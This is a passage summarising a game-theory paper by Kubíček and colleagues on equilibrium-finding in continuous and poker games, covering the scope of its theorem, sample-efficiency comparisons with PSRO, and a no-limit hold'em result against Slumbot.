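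A convex-concave game has an equilibrium in which nobody needs to randomise, so the theorem does not cover games in which players must randomise. The hider, for instance, has to mix 0 and 1, and the distance between the players is not concave in the hider's position. There is no bound or convergence proof for mixtures or for games with several moves.

The experiments covered continuous versions of Kuhn and Leduc poker and two sequential resource-allocation games. Kubíček and colleagues report that the method matched or beat PSRO's final strategies with 3.5 to 5.5 times fewer samples. They write that PSRO came closer to equilibrium with longer training, because it keeps adding Gaussians while their method has a fixed number. In every game except Kuhn poker, they estimated exploitability by training an opponent, and some estimates were negative even though true exploitability cannot be negative.

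They also trained the method on full no-limit Texas hold'em for four days on a single graphics processor, without card abstraction, fixed bet sizes or nested subgame solving. Over 900,000 hands, it won 13.5 mbb per hand against the latest version of Slumbot, with a margin of error of 36.7, so the two programs were about equal. Local best response lost about 1,623 mbb per hand to it, but Lisý and Bowling's tests showed that such a loss does not mean the strategy is hard to exploit.
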